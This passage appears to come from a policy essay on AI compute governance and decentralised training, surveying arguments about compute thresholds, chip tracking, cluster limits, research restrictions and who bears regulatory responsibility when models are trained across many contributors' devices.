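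Dean Ball doubts that compute thresholds will last, for reasons that have little to do with slow links. In *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* (Hyperdimensional, 2024), Ball argues that computing keeps getting cheaper, so a fixed threshold eventually covers small companies, while raising it would exempt more efficient models that are just as capable. Eighteen months after OpenAI released GPT-4, models with eight billion parameters could match its original version on important tests. A model can also do better by using more computation on each answer, which a training threshold does not count.

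More efficient training methods would eventually help the laptops too. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. In a year, thirty laptops perform about 2,100 times less computation than the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations. Progress would close that gap in seven years at the slower rate and in less than two at the faster one. Limited memory and the radio link would delay this, and progress may not continue at either rate. Still, better algorithms are probably a greater threat to compute thresholds than better ways of connecting laptops.

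Heim and colleagues argue that the most capable models will still come from a few developers with very large clusters, as long as more compute keeps producing better results. This is reassuring if the main danger comes from the most advanced models at the time, but much less so if any model above a certain level of ability is dangerous, because smaller groups will reach that level later.

Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, takes the second view and wants governments to act before this happens. *The Closing Window* asks whether they could still stop frontier development if they decided it was too dangerous. Barnett considers the spread of chips and advances in distributed training difficult to reverse, and algorithmic progress almost impossible to reverse. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a few chips can then run it, so Barnett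 thinks governments have to impose controls before a model is trained. Nobody knows where the point of no return is, and governments may recognise it only after passing it.

Ball accepts much the same trends but draws nearly the opposite conclusion, that governments should assume they do not control AI, build institutions that can deal with its effects, and learn to use it well themselves. Ball argues that controlling AI too tightly could push development out of sight, as the war on drugs did with the drug trade. Ball accepts thresholds as a temporary way to identify the largest developers, and thinks training on millions of home computers is unlikely.

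Mueller (2024), in *Rethinking AI Governance*, rejects governing AI as a separate technology. What people call AI relies on the same data, chips, networks and software as other computing, so controlling it would mean controlling nearly all computing. Mueller would instead regulate particular uses of machine learning, according to the abstract in The Living Library's *It's Just Distributed Computing*.

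Ansari calls Mueller's objection the strongest sceptical position and thinks supporters of compute governance have to answer it. The obvious answer is that current rules cover only very large training runs and leave ordinary computers alone. That answer works only as long as dangerous abilities require such runs. If a single consumer graphics card could produce those abilities, the objection would be much harder to answer, and Barnett agrees that controlling compute would probably become infeasible.

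Long argues that decentralised training would make advanced AI safer because the public would know what data went into a model, many people would share decisions about it, and companies would have less reason to race each other. Long works for Pluralis Research, which builds such systems, but calls the difficulty of switching them off their "core risk".

Part of Long's argument depends on a network in which no participant can obtain the whole model. People could then use the model only through the network, so they could not remove its safeguards on their own. Data-parallel tools such as Grove offer no such protection. The protection would also prevent independent researchers from examining the complete model on their own computers.

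### Privacy, competition and research

Decentralised training can use data that its owners do not want to hand over. Kryś and colleagues mention private conversations, car data and security-camera recordings. A hospital or law firm could train on its own computers without sending documents to an AI company, and organisations in different countries could train a model together while each kept its data in its own country. A single owner with a few Macs gets much of this benefit without decentralisation.

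The benefit for competition is less certain. *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (2026) argues that if consumer devices can share training, networks of small organisations could produce capable models without a large data centre. Kryś and colleagues expect the biggest companies to keep their lead, because they can adopt the same methods and still have far more chips. Smaller developers might gain more from cheaper training than from any chance of overtaking the biggest companies.

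Training without data centres could help researchers a good deal. Ball notes that most universities have at most a few hundred graphics processors, which the whole faculty shares. Several universities could pool theirs for an experiment that none could run alone. A class could also train a small model on its own laptops and examine every stage of training.

Open research can also be centralised. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) describes a run on computing power donated by a foundation, with public code, experiments and training logs. The model uses 23 billion of its parameters for each token and trains on 18 trillion tokens, which takes about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly 100 times the compute for Pluralis-8B. Few researchers will find such a donor, but for those who do, this is a much faster way to study a large model.

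### Possible responses and their costs

*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) includes how to identify attempts at decentralised training among its unsolved questions. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) recommends countermeasures including whistleblowing, chip tracking, forensic accounting, and limits on the memory and computing power of clusters.

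A memory limit would require clusters with more memory than the limit to register and accept monitoring. This is fairly unintrusive as long as it affects only specialised equipment, but the limit that Scher and colleagues proposed might already cover a cluster of a few Mac Studios. Barnett says governments could also lower the permitted size of unmonitored clusters, though he acknowledges that this would make tracking harder and more intrusive.

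Chip tracking could start with a register of advanced chips. A chip can also help prove its location by answering messages from servers in known places. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,500 kilometres away. Ansari cites an estimate that a few dozen servers would be enough and that the system would cost less than $1 million over several years.

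Barnett would require new AI chips to prove their location and stop working if they could not. Governments would also limit direct sales to small buyers and encourage them to rent chips in the cloud. For data-centre chips, these rules would mostly burden companies. Applying them to laptops and phones would let governments track the devices' owners, and neither Barnett nor Ansari proposes that.

Some researchers want chips that count their own operations, or that stop working unless an authority renews their licence. Ansari reports estimates that such chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. Countries that import chips are also likely to object if a foreign government can switch those chips off.

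Limiting the speed of connections between chips looks less promising. One proposal would cap connections outside an approved group of chips at 1 GB/s, but this is 40 times the speed of the 200 Mbit/s radio link, so the cap would not slow it. Methods such as DiLoCo have also made fast connections less important, and Ansari rates limits built into the chips as speculative.

Barnett also suggests that internet providers could look for traffic that resembles training. They would have to examine the connections of many people who have nothing to do with AI, and Barnett expects that skilled opponents might avoid detection anyway. Providers would not see the traffic of a group that trains over AWDL. Finding such a group would require searches or informants, which would be far out of proportion to what thirty laptops can do.

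The most intrusive measure in *The Closing Window* is a restriction on research that advances distributed training. Governments would impose it as part of the ban on large training runs that Barnett describes, and might also track researchers and interview them regularly. The restriction would probably cover further work on DiLoCo and SparseLoCo, even when the purpose is to train small models on ordinary computers.

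Rules on release and use interfere least with groups that train models for themselves. They could require tests before anyone publishes a capable model, or punish particular harmful uses, regardless of which computers did the training. But they can take effect too late, because a use rule applies only once someone uses the model, and a release rule cannot bring back a model published in violation of it. Heim and colleagues therefore think that earlier controls may be justified for catastrophic harms, which nobody could compensate for afterwards.

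Rules on use are also hard to enforce if a model runs on many people's computers. *Beyond Training* (2026) argues that regulators should plan for such networks from the start rather than treat them as an exception. If regulators cannot verify what a network is doing, the paper proposes governing the chips it runs on instead. For laptops, that would bring back the privacy problems of tracking personal devices.

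### Who is responsible when nobody is in charge

The European Commission usually treats the coordinator as the provider. This works for Covenant AI and would work for a laptop group in which one person chose the model and invited the others. It is less clear whom a regulator should hold responsible for a network with no coordinator.

Holding every contributor responsible would often be unfair. Someone who lends a graphics card to a project like Pluralis-8B has only part of the model and may never see what the whole model can do. Most contributors can only leave the project, so it would make more sense to start with the people who can change it by writing the software, deciding who may join, or running the machines that keep it going.

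Anyone who publishes the finished model is another obvious candidate for these duties, since publishing it is a separate decision from contributing to the training. Long's proposed network would never publish the model. Its contributors would own shares in the model and could sell access to it. A regulator would then have to deal with the owners, and could reasonably expect those with large shares to take on more of the duties than someone who had lent a laptop for a weekend.
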